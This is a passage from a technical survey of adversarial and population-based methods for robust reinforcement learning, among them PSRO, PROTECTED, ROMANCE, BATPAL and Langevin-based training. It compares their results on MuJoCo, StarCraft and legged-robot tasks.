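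Lanier and colleagues also used the grid world to compare PSRO directly with simultaneous training. When they trained the agent and adversary together on the FARR objective, the policies cycled and never settled. The adversary has to hide the goal unpredictably at equilibrium, but it was nearly deterministic during most of this training.

They then applied horizontal forces to the torsos of Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Each adversary consists of two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which define a probability distribution over the force at each step. The push is strong and steady in one direction if $\alpha$ is much larger than $\beta$, and in the other direction if it is much smaller. A mixture that chooses between these settings once per rollout acts like a strong, steady wind from an unknown side, which ordinary Gaussian noise can't produce.

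With so few parameters, Lanier and colleagues could test the worst case almost exhaustively. They trained seven agents against each of 121 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to find out which were feasible, then recorded each method's lowest average return over the feasible ones. FARR did well at all three thresholds they tried on each robot. Ordinary max-min training failed throughout, even though it also used PSRO, because its adversaries kept choosing forces that no agent could withstand. Domain randomization did well only in some settings, such as Hopper with a threshold of 600.

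A practical weakness of FARR is that it draws three new adversaries at random in each round and trains a separate agent against each to check whether that adversary is feasible. Random search works when an adversary has two parameters but would almost never find a good neural-network adversary. The designer also has to choose $\lambda$, though that may be easier than setting a separate limit on every possible disturbance.

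### Keeping several agents and choosing among them

A cautious agent gives up some return whenever conditions are mild or predictable, as the bracing agent does in a wind that always blows from the north. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) avoid this loss in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* by keeping several agents and learning after deployment which one to use. They designed their method, PROTECTED, for attacks on observations.

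Each new agent trains alongside an attacker, which is trained to find conditions where the new agent does much better than every agent already in the set, rather than conditions that make the return as low as possible. In the wind game, if the set starts with only the bracing agent, leaning north against a north wind offers a gain of 3, and so does leaning south against a south wind. Once both leaning agents join the set, no other policy offers a gain. PROTECTED keeps all three agents, while PSRO ends up using only the bracing agent.

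After deployment, PROTECTED draws one agent at the start of each episode and raises the probability of agents that have earned high returns. This is a bandit algorithm, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. With $K$ agents, $T$ episodes and at most one point per step for $H$ steps, its average shortfall compared with always using the best agent in the set is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}}.$$

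For five agents and 800 episodes, this is about 20% of the maximum possible return. It holds even if the attacker changes over time, but only relative to the agents in the set.

Liu and colleagues tested sets of five agents, with these average returns:

| | Hopper | Walker2d | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-PPO, no attack | 3,616 | 4,156 | 6,032 | 5,596 |
| PROTECTED, no attack | 3,652 | 6,319 | 7,095 | 5,769 |
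| WocaR-PPO, strongest attack | 2,579 | 2,722 | 4,269 | 3,164 |
| PROTECTED, strongest attack | 2,896 | 5,803 | 4,411 | 4,312 |

PROTECTED did better on every task, with and without the attack. Under attack, its return was only 3% higher on Half-Cheetah but more than twice as high on Walker2d. Part of the Walker2d gain comes from having a much better policy even without an attack, where PROTECTED was already ahead by 52%. In a separate test, sets of at most three agents were enough to beat the baselines. PROTECTED took about twice as long to train as the comparison methods.

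The main drawback is that PROTECTED needed up to 800 episodes after deployment to identify the best agent, which is almost two hours of continuous hopping if every episode runs its full eight seconds. A real robot might fall repeatedly during that time, so the method suits conditions that persist for a long time and failures that do little damage. A single robust agent is safer if the first fall could destroy the robot.

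A small set of agents isn't always enough. Liu and colleagues constructed a problem with only two states and two actions in which staying close to the best possible return against every attacker takes at least $2^H$ agents, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. For 20 steps, that is more than a million agents. The MuJoCo results suggest that walking robots are much easier than this, at least under the attacks tested.

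### PSRO and coupled attacks since 2025

Most recent uses of these methods have been outside robot control. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) uses learned best responses to train attackers and defenders of computer networks. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) applies the double oracle method to attackers who feed false traffic data to navigation systems. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the policies and the environments that challenge them, and a PSRO-style procedure builds the two populations.

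*TCRL* (2026) uses GRAD's coupled disturbances without its population. It trains agents that must also obey safety constraints against coupled attacks on their observations. The limit on how much the disturbance can change between steps adjusts to the size of the previous disturbance.

Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, compute approximate equilibria for observation attacks when both sides can remember the past. They prove that in some problems no single policy is optimal for every starting state, even with unlimited memory, so their algorithm solves the game for a given distribution of starting states. It works on finite games, the largest of which is a 12-step lookahead in the Atari game Freeway. These games are much smaller than continuous-control tasks with a thousand steps, but a solver like this could be used to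 measure how close PSRO gets to a known equilibrium on small problems.

None of these studies trains a robot against physical forces or altered torques. The main evidence on PSRO for those disturbances still comes from the GRAD and FARR experiments of 2022 and 2023.

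## Making the adversaries behave differently

PSRO produces new behaviour as a by-product, because an adversary that repeats an old attack gains nothing against an agent that already withstands it. RAP relies on random starting weights and gradient noise to vary its adversaries, and never measures whether they disturb the robot in different ways. Other methods deliberately make the adversaries differ, but their definitions of a difference vary, and an adversary can satisfy some of them without adding a new kind of attack.

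### Different weights, same push

RAP's adversaries all train against the same agent, so they can easily converge on the same weakness, whatever weights they started from.

The limit on the disturbance makes the adversaries' attacks even more alike. At RAP's limit of ±0.25, two networks that output 0.3 and 3 apply the same torque.

Two networks can also have very different weights and identical outputs. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, rearranges the weights but leaves the network's function unchanged. The units in a layer of 64 can be ordered in about $10^{89}$ ways, all of which give the same function. But changing a single parameter can turn an adversary's steady north wind into a steady south wind. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor guide to how differently the adversaries behave.

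### Comparing actions, states and damage

A more direct method compares the adversaries' actions in the same state. Let $v_j(\cdot\mid s)$ be adversary $j$'s probability distribution over actions in state $s$, and let $\bar v$ be the average of the $n$ distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the adversaries are from their average:

$$D(s)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(v_j(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\bar v(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

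If one adversary pushes north with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the average is 0.5 and

$$D=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx0.37.$$

Two identical adversaries score 0, and two that never choose the same action score $\ln 2\approx0.69$, the maximum for a pair.

But different actions can have nearly the same effect. Suppose one adversary pushes north on even steps and south on odd steps, while another does the reverse. They score the maximum at every step, yet each one's pushes cancel out and the robot follows almost the same path. Adversaries with similar actions can also have very different effects. If two adversaries draw Gaussian pushes with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0.05 and −0.05, $D$ is only about 0.001. Over 1,000 steps, the pushes add up to an average of 50 units north for one and 50 south for the other, with a standard deviation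 of about 32.

Comparing the states the robot reaches would solve both problems. But two adversaries can lead to different states without exposing different flaws, for example if both shove the hopper over in the same way, one after one second and the other after two.

The remaining option is to compare the damage done to several agents. In the wind game, each leaning agent earns 10 in one wind and 0 in the other, so the two winds clearly differ. A test with only the bracing agent would miss this. A related measure is how much an agent loses by having trained for the wrong adversary:

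$$J(\theta^*_k,\phi_k)-J(\theta^*_j,\phi_k),$$

where $\theta^*_k$ is the best response to adversary $k$. The gap is 10 for the two winds and 0 for two copies of the same wind. This is probably the most relevant measure for robustness, but it requires training a separate agent for every adversary.

BRDiv, a method for generating varied teammates, uses nearly the same idea. As *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes it, each teammate has its own best-response partner. The teammate earns reward for scoring well in self-play and loses reward for scoring well with other teammates' partners.

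### A score that agents can fake

Training directly on such a score can teach policies to sabotage each other instead of finding different ways to play. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, studied a cooperative cooking game. Earlier diversity methods reward policies for scoring well in self-play and badly with each other. Policies trained with one such method earned 240 in self-play but only 1.25 in mixed pairs, because when paired with a stranger they stood in front of the plate dispenser and blocked it. From the scores alone, they seemed to have learned incompatible ways of cooking.

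Lauffer and colleagues ruled this out by requiring every policy to be a best response to some possible partner. Each policy trains only to score well with a partner called the manipulator, which acts to steer the policy towards diversity. With this change, mixed pairs also earned 240. So that kitchen allowed very little real variety, and the differences measured by the earlier method had come from sabotage.

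A disturbance adversary could exploit a similar loophole if training rewarded it for the gap in returns. Since it observes the robot's state, it could learn to recognise the gait of its own best response and leave that agent alone, while shoving every other agent. The population would then score well on diversity even if all its adversaries used the same shove. The best-response requirement wouldn't prevent this, because in a zero-sum game an adversary that minimises the agent's return already satisfies it.

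Genuine diversity may not be enough for robustness either. In a coin-collecting game, Lauffer and colleagues trained attackers to find partners with whom the victim did badly but another agent did well. Against these attackers, a policy from self-play earned 0.16, one from diversity training earned 0.25, and one that had trained against this kind of attacker earned 0.84.

### Policies that repel one another

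Stein variational policy gradient makes policies move apart during training. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, used it to choose simulator settings. It trains $N$ policies, called particles, with the update

$$\phi_i\leftarrow\phi_i+\frac{\epsilon}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[k(\phi_j,\phi_i)\,\nabla_{\phi_j}U(\phi_j)+\tau\,\nabla_{\phi_j}k(\phi_j,\phi_i)\Big].$$

Here $U(\phi_j)$ is particle $j$'s expected reward, $\epsilon$ is the step size, and the kernel $k$ measures how similar two particles are. The first term moves each particle towards higher reward, using its own gradient and those of similar particles. The second term pushes similar particles apart, with a strength set by $\tau$.

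For example, if each particle has one parameter and the kernel is $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between two particles, the repulsion before scaling by $\tau$ is $2d\,e^{-d^2}$. It peaks at about 0.86 when $d$ is 0.7 and falls to less than 0.001 when $d$ is 3. Exact copies don't repel each other, so the particles need different starting points.

The kernel usually compares network parameters, so the method directly encourages diverse parameters. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumes that this also makes the training tasks diverse. That is plausible for small changes to a network, but two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units can have very different parameters and still choose the same tasks.

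The particles in Active Domain Randomization propose physical settings, such as friction or engine strength, instead of pushing the robot. The agent runs once with the proposed settings and once with the normal ones, and a classifier predicts which rollout is which. A particle earns more reward when the rollouts are easy to tell apart, because the agent is then behaving unusually and may be struggling with the task. The agent trains only on the proposed settings.

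On a simulated moon lander, Mehta and colleagues varied the engine's strength from 8 to 20 (normally 13). The particles sampled strengths roughly evenly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines, and moved to weak ones once the agent had mastered those. The final agent did nearly as well as one trained on a hand-picked range of difficult engines, while an agent trained on uniformly drawn settings still failed with weak engines. Simulated arm tasks with two and eight varied settings showed similar gains.

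These experiments don't show how much the repulsion helped, because uniform sampling, the main comparison, lacks both the repulsion and the search for difficult settings. The moon lander also had only one setting to vary, and simply concentrating on weak engines had already worked well there.

### ROMANCE: varying when and whom to attack

ROMANCE, introduced in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (2023), is the most developed diversity method for learned attackers. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues designed it for teams of cooperating agents in StarCraft II battles, so its attackers don't apply forces to a robot's body.

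An attacker may interfere at most $K$ times per battle, with $K$ between 4 and 8 depending on the scenario. At each step it either waits or picks a unit. That unit must then take the action that its own value estimates rank lowest, for example walking away from a fight it should join. Attackers therefore differ only in when and whom they attack.

Training alternates between the attackers and the team, and keeps an archive of past attackers. One generation works roughly as follows:

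1. Pick a few attackers from the archive, favouring those that do the most damage. In one standard scenario, the archive holds 15 attackers and each generation uses four.
2. Train these attackers to lower the team's return, with a bonus for the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their choices. The bonus counts only states in which at least one of them attacks.
3. Compare each updated attacker with the most similar one in the archive. If they differ by more than a threshold, add the new attacker. Otherwise, keep one of the two at random.
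4. If the archive is too large, delete the oldest attacker.
5. Train the team against the selected attackers.

The attackers also receive a penalty for deviating from a reference policy that attacks only 5% of the time. Without this penalty, they tend to use up all their attacks at the start of the battle.

Step 3 keeps the attackers varied but can make them weaker, because a weak attacker can replace a similar but stronger one. The archive also preserves old attacks, which should reduce forgetting.

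Yuan and colleagues trained each method five times on six scenarios. The table shows each method's win rate, in percent, averaged over the scenarios. Each row is a type of attack at test time.

| | Ordinary training | Random attacks | RARL | RAP | ROMANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.3 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 93.7 | 96.2 |
| Random attacks | 74.6 | 76.3 | 69.4 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| New ROMANCE attackers | 32.4 | 53.5 | 57.7 | 69.7 | 83.1 |

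ROMANCE beat RAP by 13 points against new ROMANCE attackers, but by only about 3 points against random attacks, where the difference was statistically significant in just one of the six scenarios. The first test favours ROMANCE because the same procedure produced both the test attackers and the ones its team trained against, although the test attackers came from separate runs and were new to the team.

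ROMANCE also performed better when attackers could interfere more often than in training. In one scenario, the teams trained with eight attacks per battle. When tested with 14, ROMANCE won 41.5% of battles, compared with 18.6% for RARL and 14.0% for RAP.

RAP's attackers seem to have been too similar. Yuan and colleagues plotted attackers' behaviour on a two-dimensional map. Attackers from RAP-style training clustered in a few areas, while ROMANCE's spread widely. Such maps distort distances, so this is only rough evidence. ROMANCE's attackers also did more damage in all six scenarios, so ROMANCE's better results could come from stronger attackers, more varied ones, or both.

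An ablation in one scenario comes closer to isolating the effect of diversity. Win rates were lower when Yuan and colleagues set the weight of the diversity bonus to 0 or 0.01 than when they set it higher, and further increases made little difference. They published this result only as a chart. Even with a weight of 0, the archive rejected attackers that were too similar, so the ablation removed only part of the pressure towards diversity and may understate the value of diversity. But the bonus may also have helped the attackers find more damaging strategies, and the ablation doesn't include a check that they were equally strong with and without it.

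ROMANCE remains a common baseline for robust teams. Lee and colleagues included it in their 2025 comparison, and *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also included it.

### Grouping adversaries by the damage they do

Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, also study teams, but their adversary takes over one member for the whole episode. The other members don't know which one it controls or what its objective is. That objective may not be to cause the worst outcome, since a robot can also do harm by malfunctioning.

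Their method, BATPAL, sorts adversaries by severity. It first trains a reference team without any adversary, then measures how much an adversary harms that team:

$$\eta=\frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}.$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the reference team's normal return, $V$ is its return when the adversary controls one member, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest return any adversary could cause. In one StarCraft scenario, $V_{\max}$ was 15.3 and $V_{\min}$ was 4. With four equal severity levels, an adversary that reduces the return to 11 has a severity of 0.38 and belongs to level 2.

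BATPAL trains one adversary network per level. Each is trained to do as much damage as possible to the team currently in training, while keeping its damage to the reference team within its level. This limit keeps mild adversaries in the population, whereas an ordinary max-min method would make them all strong. BATPAL also trains a recurrent network that estimates, from the episode so far, which team member is compromised and how severely. This estimate is the Bayesian part of the method, and the team's policy takes it as an input.

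Kazari and Dán prove that adversaries with different severities must choose different actions. If their returns against the reference team differ by $\Delta V$, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their actions is at least

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{2}(\Delta V)^2,$$

assuming rewards between −1 and 1 and a fully visible state. The guarantee is weak for long tasks. With $\gamma=0.99$, returns can range from −100 to 100, and a difference of 10 guarantees a divergence of only 0.005.

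The converse isn't true, since adversaries with the same severity can behave in opposite ways. A reference robot that stands upright may lose as much reward in a north wind as in a south wind. Both winds then belong to the same severity level, for which BATPAL trains only one adversary. If the agent learns to lean north, the adversary can switch to a south wind, and the two can cycle as before. Severity levels ensure that the adversaries vary in harshness, but they don't guarantee that the population covers both wind directions.

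In experiments, BATPAL was much more robust than earlier methods. The table shows results against an attacker that minimises the team's reward and that none of the teams had trained against. The StarCraft columns give win rates. The other two columns give normalised rewards for a foraging task and a task in which agents spread out to cover landmarks.

| | Foraging | Spreading out | StarCraft, 5 agents | StarCraft, 10 agents |
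|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary in training | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| RAP | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| BATPAL | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Much of the gain came from the estimate of the adversary's type. Without it, the win rate in the five-agent battle fell from 0.72 to 0.33. The comparison with RAP therefore doesn't isolate the effect of more varied adversaries.

Another ablation replaced BATPAL's four adversaries with four fixed ones, which Kazari and Dán had trained to balance damage and stealth differently. In the five-agent battle, this reduced the win rate from 0.72 to 0.42 against the same attacker, and from 0.52 to 0.14 against a stealthier one. Performance fell less in the spreading-out task. Kazari and Dán conclude that diversity is necessary but not sufficient. The poor results with four varied adversaries support the claim that diversity isn't sufficient, but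 the ablation doesn't test whether it's necessary, because no team trained against four similar adversaries. The fixed adversaries also couldn't adapt to the team, which may explain the drop in performance better than the way they differed from one another.

In this setting, ROMANCE won 97% of five-agent battles without an attack, but only 23% against BATPAL's mildest adversary and 5% against its most severe. Kazari and Dán call the comparison unfair because ROMANCE had trained for a limited number of attacks per battle. Still, the result shows that the benefit of diversity can be narrow when all the training attackers follow the same rules.

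### Collecting different kinds of failure

The closest of these methods to the original problem of robust walking varies the terrain instead of the forces. In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) searched for terrains that make a trained controller fail in different ways. They used a quality-diversity algorithm, which divides possible solutions into cells by their behaviour and keeps the best one found for each cell.

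For Cassie, a two-legged robot, the search recorded five penalties: errors in turning, forward speed and sideways speed, hard foot contacts, and stumbles. It assigned each terrain to a cell based on each penalty's share of the total and whether the robot's pelvis hit the ground, then kept the terrain with the highest total penalty in each cell. Because small changes in the starting position could alter the outcome, it ran the robot 20 times on each terrain and favoured terrains that caused consistent failures.

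The search found 930 terrains for Cassie and 1,129 for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One of them showed that Cassie always veered to one side on a platform of a particular width, which hand-built tests would probably have missed.

They then continued training the controllers on different mixtures of terrain, with the same number of episodes for each. One mixture was entirely hand-built terrain, and the others were half hand-built. The table gives success rates in percent.

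| | Hand-built only | With hard random terrain | With varied failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie, hard random terrain | 92.8 | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| Cassie, new terrain from the search | 74.3 | 87.6 | 95.7 |
| ANYmal, hard random terrain | 86.5 | 95.4 | 97.6 |
| ANYmal, new terrain from the search | 59.8 | 87.6 | 91.4 |

On hard random terrain, training on varied failures nearly halved the failure rate compared with training on hard random terrain. This is stronger evidence than the results on terrain from the search, because the controllers had trained on similar examples. But the search also looked for the hardest terrain in each cell, so the improvement may come from difficulty rather than variety. The terrains were fixed before this training began, unlike adversaries that keep learning.

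Other recent methods define variety by hand. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, divided a simulated football pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and searched each for situations in which a strong trained team did much worse than a reference team. This exposed weaknesses but didn't train the team to fix them. In driving simulations, *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) gives attacking vehicles roles that determine how they attack. A designer who knows the important kinds of attack can use these methods to make sure they all appear, but one purpose of a learned adversary is to find attacks that nobody listed.

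Researchers sometimes use "diverse" more loosely. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents against what it calls a large and diverse population of attackers, each trained with different settings. Varying the settings improves the chance of finding a strong attacker, but many settings may produce the same attack.

### Has anyone isolated the effect of diversity?

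None of these experiments varies the adversaries' diversity while keeping their strength and number fixed. The ROMANCE ablation comes closest, since it changes only the weight of the diversity bonus. Work on forces and altered torques has hardly addressed the question. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, for example, compares its method with four earlier ones for training against disturbances, none of which rewards adversaries for behaving differently from one another.

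A direct test would start with a large pool of trained adversaries and measure how much each one harms several reference agents. Researchers could then choose two groups of three adversaries with the same average and worst-case damage, one with similar attacks and one with different attacks. They would train new agents against each group for the same number of steps, then train new adversaries against every finished agent.

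In the wind game, two north winds and a pair of opposite winds do equal damage to an agent that stands upright, but an agent learns to brace only when trained against the opposite pair. Whether walking robots show a similar difference is unknown. A test would have to keep the adversaries fixed during training, because their strength and variety would change if they learned. It would therefore measure the value of diversity only among fixed adversaries, and adversaries that keep adapting might need less diversity.

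## Replacing the population with one randomised adversary

A single network can also produce different winds in different rollouts if it receives a random input that selects the wind. Vinitsky and colleagues ended their 2020 paper by asking whether the benefits of RAP would disappear if one adversary could represent a mixed strategy, for example with a source of randomness added to its state. If so, researchers could drop the population and would no longer have to keep its members different.

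### One draw per rollout

The simplest design draws a random variable $z$, called a latent variable, at the start of each rollout and holds it fixed until the end. The adversary receives $z$ as an extra input at every step, and the agent doesn't. Writing $J(\theta,\phi,z)$ for the agent's expected return when the adversary runs with a given $z$, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[J(\theta,\phi,z)\big].$$

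If $z$ takes three values with equal probability, this is RAP's objective with three adversaries that share one set of weights. In the wind game, a coin toss sets $z$ to 1 or −1, and the network produces a north wind for one value and a south wind for the other. The agent can't know the wind's direction in advance, so its best response is to brace.

Redrawing $z$ at every step would undo this, because the pushes would largely cancel, like the random gusts described earlier. If the adversary instead redraws $z$ with a probability of 1% at each step, pushes of strength 1 typically add up to about 420 units over 1,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for a steady wind. The redraw rate changes how long each push lasts, but the adversary still has a 50% chance of pushing north at any given step.

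An adversary could also make its pushes last without a random input if it saw its own previous push. It could pick a direction at random on the first step and then keep repeating it. RAP's adversaries see the same state as the agent, which includes the agent's previous action but not the adversary's previous push.

Ahuja (2026), in *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains*, proves a minimax principle for a related problem in which an adversary chooses the distribution of a hidden starting state before each episode. Ahuja also runs experiments on the game Battleship. The hidden state resembles $z$ in that the adversary's choice comes before the episode, but this adversary applies no disturbances once play begins.

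### Would the network use its random input?

The objective doesn't reward the adversary for behaving differently when $z$ changes. Against a fixed agent, the adversary does just as well if it ignores $z$ and always applies the worst disturbance. RAP has the same weakness.

A small example suggests when the two settings would separate. Let the adversary push with strength $b+cz$, where $b$ is the average wind and $c$ controls how much the push depends on $z$. Suppose the agent has prepared for a push of $\ell$ and earns 10 minus the square of its error. Averaged over $z=\pm1$, its return is

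$$10-(b-\ell)^2-c^2 .$$

If $c$ starts at exactly zero, its gradient is zero and the adversary never learns to use $z$. But random starting weights will almost always make $c$ slightly positive or negative. A larger $c$ in either direction lowers the return, so the difference between the two settings of $z$ grows until the pushes reach their limit. The adversary can also lower the return by moving $b$ away from $\ell$. If the agent learns quickly and keeps $\ell$ close to $b$, this doesn't work, and the two settings end up producing opposite winds. If the agent learns slowly, both settings may reach the same limit and produce the same wind.

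The same equations describe two separate adversaries that push with strengths $b+c$ and $b-c$, so in this example one randomised network is neither better nor worse than a population of two.

A larger network would behave differently from separate ones because all settings of $z$ share its weights. Sharing could speed up learning, since every rollout trains the whole network, whereas each of RAP's three adversaries learns from only about a third of the rollouts. But it could also lead the network to settle on a mild disturbance for every $z$, while training three separately initialised networks gives three fairly independent chances of finding a strong one.

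The mixture may not be the main benefit of a population. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* concludes that the benefit of extra adversaries lies in the optimisation process, since they don't change the exact max-min solution. If that's right, giving one adversary a random input would supply the mixture but might lose much of the benefit.

### How many random numbers are enough

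The best evidence that networks learn to use a random input comes from outside robot control. In *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks*, Martin and Sandholm (2022) trained small networks that take random noise as input alongside the usual observation. One test was Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide a budget among three battlefields and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. The game has no pure-strategy equilibrium because any fixed division loses to some other division.

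Networks given no random numbers did badly. One random number helped slightly, and two or more were enough for good play. This fits the game, in which a player's first two amounts determine the third. In an auction with three simultaneous bids, two random numbers were again about as good as more, because the known equilibrium lies on a two-dimensional surface. In another game, one random number was enough to represent the equilibrium, but the networks learned faster with more.

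A disturbance adversary can choose between two winds with a single coin toss, but one that pushes on both feet and the torso may need several random numbers to cover the useful combinations of pushes.

These games consist of a single move, so noise per action and noise per rollout are the same. Martin and Sandholm suggest adding memory for games with many steps, but they don't test it. Some of their runs lasted more than 100 million optimisation steps, each of which requires two plays of the game. Each play takes little compute when the game is one move long, but this many would be impractical if every evaluation needed a full rollout of a walking robot, although policy gradients extract more information from each rollout than the method they used.

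### Adversaries that randomise at every step

Several methods make a single adversary more random without making its choices last. One is Neural Fictitious Self-Play, which Schott and colleagues describe as a "self-mixture" because the adversary plays a mixture of its own past policies. It keeps two networks. One learns the best response to the current agent, and the other learns to imitate the actions that the first has taken over the whole of training. The adversary then plays

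$$\sigma=(1-\eta)\,\bar\pi_{\text{average}}+\eta\,\bar\pi_{\text{latest}},$$

where $\eta$ is the weight on the latest policy. Ma and others used this scheme alongside RARL for simulated driving in 2018.

A network that imitates a population of wind adversaries can lose their sustained push in one direction. Suppose the best response pushed north with strength 1 for half of training and south for the other half. A Gaussian network that imitates these pushes learns a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it produces gusts that cancel out. A network whose output distribution could have two peaks would produce realistic pushes, but without memory it would still sample the direction again at every step. Storing the old policies and drawing one per rollout avoids this problem but requires keeping a population.

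Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, do give a single adversary an extra input, but theirs controls how carefully it chooses. In their method, QARL, the adversary picks an action $\bar a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(-J(s,\bar a)/\alpha\big),$$

where $J(s,\bar a)$ is the agent's expected return after that action. The temperature $\alpha$ is unrelated to the disturbance strength in earlier formulas. If one push costs the agent 2 points more than another, the adversary picks the more harmful push 88% of the time at $\alpha=1$ and only 55% of the time at $\alpha=10$. QARL draws temperatures from a distribution, starting with nearly random adversaries, and shifts it towards zero as the agent improves.

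The temperature controls how harmful the adversary is, not which way it pushes. At every temperature, two equally harmful pushes are equally likely, and the adversary chooses between them afresh at each step. Reddi and colleagues report that QARL outperformed RARL and related baselines on simulated walking and navigation. They attribute this to an easier optimisation problem early in training, which fits the evidence that strong adversaries can stop an agent from learning but has little bearing on mixtures.

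### Sampling the weights with Langevin dynamics

Randomness can also go into the networks' weights. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* starts from a game in which each side chooses a probability distribution over network parameters:

$$\max_{p}\;\min_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim q}\big[J(\theta,\phi)\big].$$

Here $p$ is a distribution over agents and $q$ is a distribution over adversaries. A solution is a mixed equilibrium, so in the wind game $q$ could put half its weight on each side. Nobody can write down a distribution over thousands of network weights, so the method tries to draw samples from it by adding noise to each gradient step:

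$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\phi)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi,\qquad
\phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta\,\nabla_\phi J(\theta,\phi)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi' .$$

The step size is $\eta$, the noise level is $\epsilon$, and $\xi$ and $\xi'$ are fresh vectors of standard Gaussian noise. This is Langevin dynamics, named after a physical model of particles that drift downhill while molecules collide with them. Against a fixed adversary and with small steps, the agent's parameters eventually visit each setting with probability proportional to $e^{J/\epsilon^2}$, so they visit good settings often but don't stop at the nearest one.

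The practical algorithm, MixedNE-LD, stores just one parameter vector for each side. In each round:

1. Copy the current agent and adversary.
2. Take up to 15 noisy steps with each copy, while its opponent's parameters stay at their values from the start of the round.
3. Keep a running average of each copy's parameters along the way.
4. Move the current parameters most of the way to that average.

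The average of a mixture can be quite unlike the mixture. If one parameter sets the wind, with 1 for north and −1 for south, an equal mixture of the two averages to 0, which is no wind. In the robot experiments, the newest sample made up 90% of the running average, so such complete cancellation was unlikely. But this weighting also kept the stored adversary close to the latest sample, so the agent again faced one adversary at a time.

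The noise also faded quickly, shrinking by 0.005% per update to less than 1% of its initial level after 100,000 updates. Later training was therefore close to ordinary gradient updates, whatever mixture the early noise produced. At test time, the agent was a single deterministic policy.

### Escaping bad solutions

Kamalaruban and colleagues say that their toy examples are meant to show more stable training, not that a mixed equilibrium is a better goal. In one example, the agent picks a number $\theta$ to raise

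$$f=\theta^2\phi^2-\theta\phi,$$

and the adversary picks $\phi$ to lower it, both between −2 and 2. The equilibrium is $\theta=\phi=0$. But both gradients also vanish wherever $\theta\phi=0.5$. If both players start at about 0.79 and follow their gradients, they end up at $\theta=1$ and $\phi=0.5$. The agent's return there is −0.25, the worst it could get against this adversary, and it could earn 2 by jumping to $\theta=-2$. It stays put because its gradient is zero.

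Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient training gets stuck in this way whenever $\theta\phi$ starts above 0.5, while noisy training moves back towards the equilibrium on average. The proven movement is small, since with their step size of 0.1, two noisy steps from this trap reduce $\theta\phi$ from 0.5 to about 0.489. The proof also uses noise a hundred times larger than their toy experiments. Those experiments took 50 steps against a frozen opponent in each round, which probably helped a lot, because a tiny nudge away from the agent's worst point grows with every step while the adversary is frozen.

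They then used DDPG, which trains a deterministic policy with the help of a critic, to train agents on eight MuJoCo tasks. They used the noisy-action model with the adversary's share set at 10%, and ran each method with five seeds for 500,000 simulated steps per run. They compared MixedNE-LD with two methods that used the same game, one with ordinary gradient updates and the other with Extra-Adam, an optimiser that looks one step ahead before each update. MixedNE-LD was more robust overall when the robots' mass and friction changed. It also did well on the inverted pendulum, where the earlier noisy-action method of Tessler and colleagues had failed.

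MixedNE-LD used more computation than the baselines in this comparison. Its number of inner steps rose from 1 to 15 during training, and each inner step included another critic update. If the algorithm updated once per simulated step, this schedule gave it about nine times as many gradient steps as the baselines. Its noise settings were also chosen from 24 combinations on each task, compared with 6 for each baseline.

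In a simpler and more revealing experiment, Kamalaruban and colleagues removed the adversary and added the noise to ordinary DDPG. They took one inner step per update, which avoided the extra gradient steps. The agents were still much more robust to changed conditions than the baselines, including agents that had trained against an adversary with ordinary gradients. Since this experiment had no adversaries to mix, the noise must have helped in some other way, perhaps by improving exploration or by steering the agent towards policies that tolerate small changes.

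### Training on a lower quantile

The Duke team that proposed ROLAH has since replaced the group of adversaries with a distribution over adversaries. Dong and colleagues want to correct for both weak adversaries, which make training over-optimistic, and implausible ones, which make it over-pessimistic. Their 2025 method uses variational optimisation, which searches for the parameters of a distribution instead of a single best point.

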